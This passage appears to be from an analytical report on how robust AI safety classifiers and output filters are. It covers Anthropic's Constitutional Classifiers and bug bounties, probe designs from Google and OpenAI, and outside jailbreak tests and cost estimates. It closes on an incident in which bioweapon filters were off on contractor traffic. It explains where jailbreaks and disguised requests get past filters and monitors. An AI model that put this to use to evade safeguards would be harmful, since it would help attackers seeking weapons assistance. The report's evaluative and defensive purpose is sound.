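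The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mostly use AI to correct and polish their writing, and that this makes spam harder to detect. The first claim fits what the researchers found in the emails. The second is plausible but can't be confirmed from the study's data, which included only malicious emails that Barracuda had already detected and so left out any AI-written spam that filters missed. At least half the spam that Barracuda caught was AI-written, so using a language model doesn't guarantee that a message will get past filters. Barracuda also found signs that attackers were trying different wordings to see which ones got past defences.

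Tests on phishing, which tries to trick people into revealing passwords or sending money, suggest that the effect of AI writing on a filter depends on what the filter looks for. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed this research in *SoK* and found that AI-written phishing has fewer spelling and grammar errors and reads more like ordinary business writing. Filters that look for clumsy text therefore lose a useful sign. But a phishing email still has to persuade its reader to do something, and false urgency or a false identity can give it away however well it is written.

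Nahmias and colleagues, whose work the review covers, used language models to look for such signs of manipulation, and trained a classifier on older phishing emails and harmless ones, with no AI-written phishing. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that the classifier had an F1 score of 91% on a test with 333 AI-written phishing emails aimed at particular people, so at least some of what it learned carried over. An F1 score doesn't measure how many legitimate emails the classifier would flag in a real inbox.

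Better writing shouldn't weaken sender reputation or authentication much, since neither depends on the text. Personalization could be a bigger problem. If every recipient gets a different message, one person's report is less useful for recognizing the other messages, and a sender who targets only a few people may attract too few complaints to damage a domain's reputation.

Each phishing email that a filter misses may also do more harm. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, researchers sent phishing emails to 7,700 participants, and those that a model had tailored to the recipient got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. If phishing emails became three times as persuasive, a filter would have to cut its misses by two-thirds to keep the number of people who click from rising.

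## Developers' own red-teaming of output filters

Output filters are too new to have a record like the Spam Archive. Much of the evidence comes from developers' tests of their own filters. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed results. It built two versions of a system called Constitutional Classifiers, paid people to attack them, and reported how often the attacks succeeded.

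The tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's researchers focused on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur would need detailed and reliable answers about most of them.

### How the first version worked

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the researchers built the first version:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the filter should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
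2. They had a language model with no training to refuse write questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. They also added harmless questions written by contractors.
3. They trained two language models on this material as classifiers. One examines the user's prompt, and the other examines the answer as Claude writes it.
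4. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. For example, the filter could block at most an extra 0.5% of the longer conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

The output classifier has to work before the answer is complete, so after each token (a word or part of a word) it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer if this score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the scores after three successive tokens would be 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The answer stops at the second token, so the low third score makes no difference. To reflect this, the researchers gradually changed the training target from the score at each token to the highest score so far.

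Written rules also make the classifiers easier to maintain. Anthropic can't rely on user reports as email providers do, but it can add a category to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

### Attacks on the first version

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part. Anthropic estimated that these participants spent 4,720 hours on the test (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so the company usually describes it as "over 3,000 hours".

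The participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but none had more than five in full detail. One report seemed at first to have succeeded, but a software error had let users see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer, which even a perfect classifier would not have prevented.

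The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was unusable in a real product. The researchers then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless topics. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The increase in refusals, about 19 in 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

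These results are less impressive together than they seem, because they come from different systems. Red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking a filter that blocked almost half of all requests. The low refusal rate was measured on another filter, which they had not attacked.

A public challenge in February 2025 was a harder test. Anthropic reported that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days. Over the next two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

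Attackers had two advantages that they would lack in practice. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week, although in normal use it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix weaknesses as it found them. On the other hand, the prizes were small compared with what a well-funded group might spend.

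### The second version

Testers later found ways past the first version, partly because its output classifier examined answers without the prompts that produced them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes three changes that Anthropic made in response.

An **exchange classifier** replaces the separate classifiers for prompts and answers. It examines the prompt first, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens with the prompt in view, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be plainly harmful as a reply to a particular question. The change increased the compute needed to run the filter by about 50%, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

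In a two-stage cascade, a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first threshold can be low because a flag at that stage leads only to a second check. In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the accurate classifier on everything. Newer models and more efficient software reduced this further.

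The final system replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe that reuses Claude's own activations. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimated that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, roughly 21,000 times fewer than the 8 billion or so needed by a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Training the probe required some care, because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same innocent sentence, and ordinary training would push the score for that sentence towards 50%. The researchers therefore gave the error at each position *t* a weight of

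*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ/τ),

where *z*ₜ is the probe's score, averaged over 16 tokens so that a single odd word has little effect, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. With τ = 1 and scores of −3, 0 and 3 at three positions, the weights are about 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%. A low score on the innocent opening of a harmful answer therefore hardly counts as an error. A high score anywhere in a harmless answer counts heavily, as it should, since it would cut off the answer.

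When the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier examines it too, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe and a small classifier worked better together than two separate classifiers did. The probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated, so one was more likely to catch what the other missed. This is some evidence that probes add a partly independent layer of protection, though nobody had adapted these attacks to the combined system.

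### Has the filter become harder to beat?

Anthropic ran further bug bounties on four systems: an updated first version, the exchange classifier, the cascade and the final system. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got answers to at least six of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
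|---|---|---|---|
| Updated first version | 0.01871 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.00885 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.00878 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 0.00505 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and easy to verify. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the original. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that is measured against the 2025 refusal rate of 0.38%. The updated first version had already lowered the rate to 0.073%, so the later changes reduced refusals by about a third. The final system refused more than the cascade did, which may partly explain its lower vulnerability rate.

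The vulnerability rate appears to have fallen by almost three-quarters, but that estimate is based on very few findings. If attackers find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate, the number they find follows a Poisson distribution, which gives a range of underlying rates compatible with each count.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Queries | 95% interval per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
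| Updated first version | 13 | 695,000 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

For the final system, the upper limit is the rate at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of finding one vulnerability or none. If μ is the expected number of findings, this means solving

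e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025,

which gives μ ≈ 5.57, or 0.028 per thousand queries. The lower limit is the rate at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of finding at least one, which gives μ ≈ 0.025, or about 0.0001 per thousand. The first version's rate of 0.019 is well inside this range.

In a direct comparison, too, this measure alone doesn't establish that the final system is harder to beat than the updated first version. If the two were equally easy to beat, the 14 vulnerabilities would split between them roughly in proportion to the number of queries, and the final system would have one or none about 15% of the time. If attackers had found five vulnerabilities in about a million queries, almost the same rate, the corresponding probability would have been below 1%.

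Red-teaming found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries across the three later systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the updated first version. If all the systems were equally easy to beat, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur about 4% of the time. The exchange classifier, which all three later systems use in some form, probably helped.

Anthropic also changed the bounty between systems. For the cascade and the final system, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made attacks easier. But it paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting some attacks that would have counted. The filters also protected different Claude models. The Poisson calculation treats queries as independent, although one persistent person may learn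 from thousands of failures before succeeding.

Attackers' reported hours don't show a clear trend either. They found four jailbreaks that got the updated first version to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. The only such jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The one vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours and did not work on all eight questions.

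Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours. Participants in the 2025 challenge found one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, 1,736 hours of red-teaming would find none about 63% of the time, so this result doesn't show an improvement over the first version.

According to a footnote in the paper, no jailbreak of the cascade found through the bounty produced answers to every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty rates are therefore a poor guide to what the most capable attackers can do.

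### How useful the answers are after a bypass

Even if an attack gets past a filter, the filter may still provide some protection if the attack makes the model's answers worse. Anthropic tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half.

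Newer models lose much less capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five science benchmarks that mostly cover biology. On average, the jailbreaks reduced the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, by 33.1%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting by only 7.7%.

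But an attacker doesn't have to use an average jailbreak. The strongest attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's score by about 2%. On the three models protected by Constitutional Classifiers, it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the latest deployed classifier. The versions that best evaded the classifier did not reduce the quality of the answers any further. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, should not assume that jailbreaks make a model much less capable.

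The loss may remain larger on some tasks. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced scores by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning, but by 12.0% on the benchmark that requires the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a smaller set of jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. All the questions were harmless, so the results apply to weapons only if jailbreaks affect harmful answers in the same way. Most of the 28 jailbreaks fail against current classifiers, so the averages mainly describe attacks that a real attacker could not use.

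Better models can weaken a filter's protection without making the filter less accurate. A stronger model can give good answers despite an attack that would have confused its predecessors, so each successful bypass becomes more useful to the attacker.

### Results from Google and OpenAI

Google has tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* covers only prompts, not outputs, but it reports both false alarms and misses. The table compares the probe the researchers selected for further study with a much more expensive classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to look for misuse.

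| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain harmful requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Newly disguised requests missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe missed few known jailbreaks, but it missed more than two-fifths of the requests that another model had newly disguised. Testing it only on known jailbreaks would have made it look much more robust than it was. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt.

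They had more success with ordinary distribution shift. A simple probe trained on short prompts missed 13.7% of short harmful requests but 99.1% of those in very long prompts, because it averaged its score over the whole text. The selected probe was also trained only on short prompts, but it used the highest average score from any short stretch of text and missed 3.0% of the long ones. Training a probe on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. As in Anthropic's system, a cascade was efficient. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's score was inconclusive gave a lower overall error than using Flash for everything, though with wide margins of error, and cost about a fiftieth as much.

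OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar design. On the two larger models in the GPT-5.6 family, classifiers read the model's activations in higher-risk uses and can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. A fast classifier also checks all conversations for biology or cybersecurity topics, and a slower reasoning model then decides what to block. On a deliberately difficult test set, the system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for this test, so we can't calculate Youden's J.

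OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, which supports the finding that strong attacks need not make answers worse. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. This shows that OpenAI could fix a known weakness, but not how well the filter would resist a new attack. The UK AI Security Institute found new universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of its own testing.

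Some of the improvement came from stricter filtering. OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and that they can also hinder harmless users. The company lets users retry blocked prompts on a less capable model.

OpenAI put more of its effort into the model's own refusals for its next release, GPT-6 Astra. According to *Path to Astra*, the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that unsafe responses to the most serious biology prompts fell from 5.7% to 0.2%. Neither figure measures the output filter, but a model that refuses more reliably leaves fewer harmful answers for the filter to catch. Astra also refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1% for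 GPT-5.6 Sol.

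## Independent tests of output filters

Developers choose which results about their own filters to publish, so outside tests are a useful check, though outsiders usually have less access. Some outsiders run freely available filters on material that may not have been in the filters' training data, and nobody changes that material in response to the results. Others attack finished products and measure how much effort a successful attack takes.

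### Public prompts and new ones

Several companies release guard models, which are classifiers that anyone can download and place around a language model. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, a gap of 57.2 percentage points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points.

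These gaps are hard to interpret because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that allows almost everything gets the harmless prompts right, so it scores better on the public set even if it is equally bad at catching harmful prompts in both sets. Young's totals are detailed enough to work out how many harmful prompts each model caught. The ranges in the table allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

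| Guard model | Reported gap (points) | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The three most accurate models did catch far fewer of the new harmful prompts. For LlamaGuard-3-8B, most or all of the reported gap disappears, because it missed most harmful prompts in both sets. A model that guessed at random would do equally well on both sets, so the ability to generalize, which Young argues should be the main measure of a guard model, does not show that a model is accurate. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which generalized best, correctly classified only about half of the harmful prompts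 and two-thirds of the harmless ones.

Young acknowledges that the results can't show whether the better models had memorized public prompts, had learned a style of prompt too narrowly, or were given a harder test. Some of the labels are also debatable. One of the paper's new prompts is a question about which security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), and a filter that allows it may well be right.

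None of this is detector decay, because Young tested every model only once. For the best models, it looks like ordinary overfitting, perhaps combined with harder prompts. But a customer who chose Qwen3Guard for its 91% score and then saw it miss two-thirds of new attacks could easily mistake this for decay, although the filter would have missed them on its first day. The results also cover only prompts. A filter that reads answers might do better, because the answer to a disguised request can still be plainly harmful.

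### Rewording the answer

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested whether guard models judge an answer differently when it is reworded. They had a small language model reword its own answers and discard versions whose meaning had changed. Then they counted how often at least one rewording of an answer changed the guard model's verdict from safe to unsafe or the reverse.

Rewording changed the verdict on 36% to 75% of the answers that a guard model had confidently scored as unsafe, depending on the model, and on less than 1% of those it had confidently scored as safe. Some of the flips from unsafe to safe probably corrected false alarms, so the higher figures likely overstate how often an accidental change of wording lets a harmful answer through. In the paper's opening example, a guard model scored one polite refusal as safe and another as unsafe. The unsafe group was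 probably also small, since figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% are typical of small counts.

Pinneri and Louizos reduced the problem without any new human labels. They trained each guard model to give all versions of an answer the same score, and chose that score cautiously. For example, five versions might get safety scores of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Because most of these are low and a few are much higher, the method trains the model towards the 25th percentile, 0.15, rather than the average, 0.39. When the researchers used the average, the guard models drifted towards calling everything safe.

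The training reduced the variation in scores by about 58% and slightly improved accuracy on a separate benchmark. For the three larger models, flips among confidently unsafe answers fell from an average of about 50% to 10%. The improvement carried over only partly to styles absent from the training, such as legal language. For the larger Llama Guard, flips among unsafe answers in these styles fell from 58% to 37%, but flips among safe answers rose from 6.5% to 10.0%, which means more false alarms.

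Sensitivity to wording could cause a filter to decay, though it isn't itself decay. If a developer upgrades its language model and the new version words its answers differently, the filter's verdicts may change even though the answers are no more or less harmful. The developer can check for this before release by running both versions' answers to the same questions through the filter.

### When the model's internal numbers change

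A filter that reads a model's internal numbers depends even more closely on the model version it was trained with. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. The embeddings came from two small Qwen models. The researchers then altered the embeddings to imitate a model update and tested the classifier again without retraining it.

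The classifier's AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, no better than chance. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence. An operator who watched only the confidence scores might not have noticed that the classifier had stopped working.

Sahoo and colleagues describe the disturbance that caused this collapse as about 2%, or a rotation of roughly 1 degree. For random noise, their formula implies something much larger. It adds noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.02 to each of at least 896 numbers, in an embedding whose total length is 1. The length of the noise is then about

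σ√*d* = 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60,

which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. It's not surprising that a classifier fails when its input changes that much.

The noise was also unrelated to any real update, and according to an appendix to the paper, real updates may change embeddings differently. The paper's evidence that training a model to follow instructions makes toxic text harder to recognize is weak, because the two models it compares also differ in size (0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters).

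Of the tests on fixed data, the one by Sahoo and colleagues most closely resembles detector decay, because the inputs change while the classifier stays the same. However, it is a simulation, and the developer controls what changes the inputs. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining such classifiers whenever the underlying model changes and checking them on newly labelled examples, which is sensible advice for the activation probes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now use.

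### Detecting a shift without labels

An operator rarely learns in real time which exchanges were harmful, so it can't measure accuracy directly. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that looks only at a classifier's scores. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample from normal traffic, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

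*D* = max |*F*(*x*) − *R*(*x*)|,

where *F*(*x*) is the share of recent scores at or below *x*, and *R*(*x*) is the share of reference scores at or below *x*. If 90% of reference scores are below 0.2 but only 60% of recent ones are, *D* is at least 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when *D* exceeds a threshold.

Leong ran 800 simulations with four classifiers and five kinds of change. Each simulation had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 altered ones, most of them harmful. In 694 simulations (86.8%), the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With the shorter window, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect the change. In a smaller test with real jailbreaks from public collections, the monitor succeeded in 17 of 20 cases.

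Leong says that the shift in all these tests was artificial, and that the experiments measure how well the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. A switch from harmless to mostly harmful traffic is also much easier to detect than a few attackers among millions of users. In further simulations, the monitor worked reliably only once about 20% of the traffic was altered. A slower method could detect a change in 4% of the traffic, after about 930 prompts. Neither method would detect 100 harmful exchanges in 10 million, as in the earlier example.

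A successful attack can also go unnoticed because the classifier gives it the same low score as a harmless prompt. This happened with most of the 22 attacks that Leong streamed after they had fooled one classifier, so the classifier's own monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing the scores with a second classifier's helped. Of 49 attacks that the first classifier scored as safe, one alternative flagged 37 and another flagged 46. But an attacker with full access to both classifiers got past both on 11 of 20 prompts.

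False alarms could also be a problem. One classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless traffic came from a more realistic mix of sources. Recalibrating the monitor on such a mix should help. The monitor might then be good at catching a botched model update, which affects every score at once, but it would be a poor defence against a single patient attacker.

### The same questions over several weeks

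SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) measures change in deployed systems more directly. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks from AI, regularly puts the same 542 biology prompts to public models. Experts wrote the prompts and sorted them into hazardous ones, which a model should refuse for general users, and benign ones, which it should answer.

Some systems changed quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign prompts on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. If refusals count as flags, its Youden's J rose from about 0.36 to 0.56. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of hazardous prompts in early October and about 80% a month later. It answered 97% to 99% of benign prompts throughout, so its J fell from about 0.86 to 0.79. In an earlier comparison, the share of hazardous prompts that Google's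 Gemini 3.1 Pro refused had risen from 46% to 74%.

SecureBio traced all three changes to blocks imposed outside the model, which suggests the developers had adjusted their filters. Anthropic has said it was reducing false alarms. Grok's decline occurred with the same prompts and no attackers, although it would look like decay on a chart. Most of the other models stayed steady, but a month is too short to rule out slow decay. A launch-day score can therefore go out of date within weeks because the developer changes the settings.

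### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, employs experts who attack AI systems and adjust their methods as they learn. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The jailbroken systems answered almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

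The jailbreaks had become harder to find in at least one area, biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that got one leading system to help with such misuse. Doing the same with another system, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

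The direction is plausible, but two measurements can't establish the size of a trend. If experts found jailbreaks at random and at a constant rate, the second of two equally strong systems would take at least 42 times as long to break as the first about 2% of the time. The 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 1.1 to 1,600. This is only a rough guide to the uncertainty, because real experts don't search at random and the first one could use a weakness that others had already found.

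Progress was also uneven. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that defences were usually weaker outside biology. In one example from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, the same model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. AISI used data from a public contest to compare models' scores on the GPQA science questions with their resistance to attacks, and found that capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them. This is some evidence against the strong form of the prediction, because it suggests that more effort still improves protection. But AISI did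 not report false-positive rates alongside the hours, so some of the added protection may have come from blocking more harmless requests.

Expert hours measure how much skilled labour an attack takes, and automation can reduce that labour abruptly. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Running such a tool requires computing time and model access, but much less expertise. Developers can respond by limiting repeated attempts and closing accounts, but a count of expert hours would not fully reflect the effect of these measures.

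### Dollars per jailbreak

FAR.AI measured costs in dollars instead. It built a toolkit that automatically combines known kinds of attack, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models under the same conditions. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

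| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

These figures estimate what someone who already had the toolkit would spend on the search. They exclude the cost of building the toolkit, and they aren't market prices for jailbreaks. FAR.AI also assumed a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert who learned from each result could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

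The $14,000 figure is a lower limit, so it partly reflects how much FAR.AI tested. If trying one attack costs $1 and one attack in 58 is universal, finding a universal attack costs $58 on average. If none of 42,000 attacks is universal, the true share could still be as high as about 3 in 42,000, at 95% confidence, so the average cost at the same $1 per attack is at least $14,000. The true cost could be far higher, and only more testing would show whether it is. It could also be lower for someone who uses methods that aren't in the toolkit.

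FAR.AI's result doesn't contradict AISI's, because FAR.AI tried combinations of known attacks, whereas AISI's experts could invent new ones. FAR.AI warns that a model with no universal jailbreak on its leaderboard isn't certified as secure.

The gap between the models is stronger evidence than either estimate alone, because all four faced the same attacks. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belongs to a known class that other developers already defend against. Grok's and Gemini's low scores are therefore evidence of a lack of maintenance or investment, not of a limit that no developer can overcome. However, a determined attacker can still choose the weakest model.

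### Success per attempt

Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. The table shows scores from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026 for three models released that November. The last column gives the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance of at least one success, if attempts are independent. For a success rate *p*, that number is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

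| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Attempts for an even chance (biological) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 11 |

A successful attack in these tests may give the attacker only one answer, which is much less than a universal jailbreak gives. The success rates therefore can't be converted into AISI's hours or FAR.AI's dollars, and are useful mainly for comparing models that faced the same attacks.

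An average over a fixed set of attacks also tends to understate the risk from someone who adapts. If 100 attacks have an average success rate of 1%, each may work once in 100 tries, or one may always work while the other 99 never do. In the second case, an attacker who finds the one that works can use it every time. A fixed set also leaves out attacks that nobody has invented yet, and developers may already have trained their filters on the ones it contains. Google's probe, for example, was much better at catching known jailbreaks than newly disguised requests.

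Gray Swan reduces the second problem by keeping its test items private and by collecting attacks from its contests, where people can respond to what a model does. In the contest that ended on 27 November 2026, the success rate per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for attacks against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for attacks against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even these rates depend on who takes part, because beginners' failures lower them and repeated use of one good attack raises them.

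*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which also takes false alarms into account. The index combines four public evaluations with a new test that uses common adversarial techniques. Each model's score rises with the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals.

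In *RefusalBench*, a May 2026 test of biology prompts, nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous requests. The share of benign prompts they refused ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6.

The index deliberately starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves more sophisticated attacks for later versions, so it is better suited to identifying poorly protected models than to ranking the strongest ones. It tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. This is realistic, since an attacker can do the same, but a closed model's lead may come from its filter, its refusal training or both.

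### Telling the filter from the model

Most adaptive tests can't isolate the effect of a filter. When a product refuses a request, either the model or a filter may have stopped it, and an attacker has to get past both. If a new version takes more time or money to beat, the developer may have improved the filter, trained the model to refuse more reliably, or fixed known jailbreaks faster. AISI credits all three for the progress it measured in biology, so its 40-fold figure doesn't measure the effect of filters alone.

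A tester with the developer's cooperation can switch off one layer of safeguards at a time. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied versions of the model with and without its biology classifiers. In one test, SecureBio asked for help evading the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders. The system refused every request with all safeguards on, but an early version refused only 2.1% with the classifiers off. Earlier models had refused 100% in the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

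A test of the complete product would have given 100% both before and after the fix. It would not have shown that the early version relied almost entirely on its filter for this task, so anyone who got past the filter would have met hardly any resistance.

Outsiders without such access can sometimes infer from the form of a refusal which layer acted. *RefusalBench* found that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which suggests that a mechanism in the service around the model produced them. But if a filter stops a request before the model answers, the tester doesn't learn whether the model would have refused it.

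## Incidents and monitoring records from deployed filters

Red-teaming measures how well a filter works while it is running. A deployed filter can also fail because some traffic never reaches it, which happened at Anthropic for eleven months.

### Traffic that no filter checked

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day.

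The cause was a software flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so no suspicious chats reached a reviewer, and Anthropic could reconstruct what had happened only from the raw transcripts. According to Darth Sahara's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the company did not notice the problem until April 2026.

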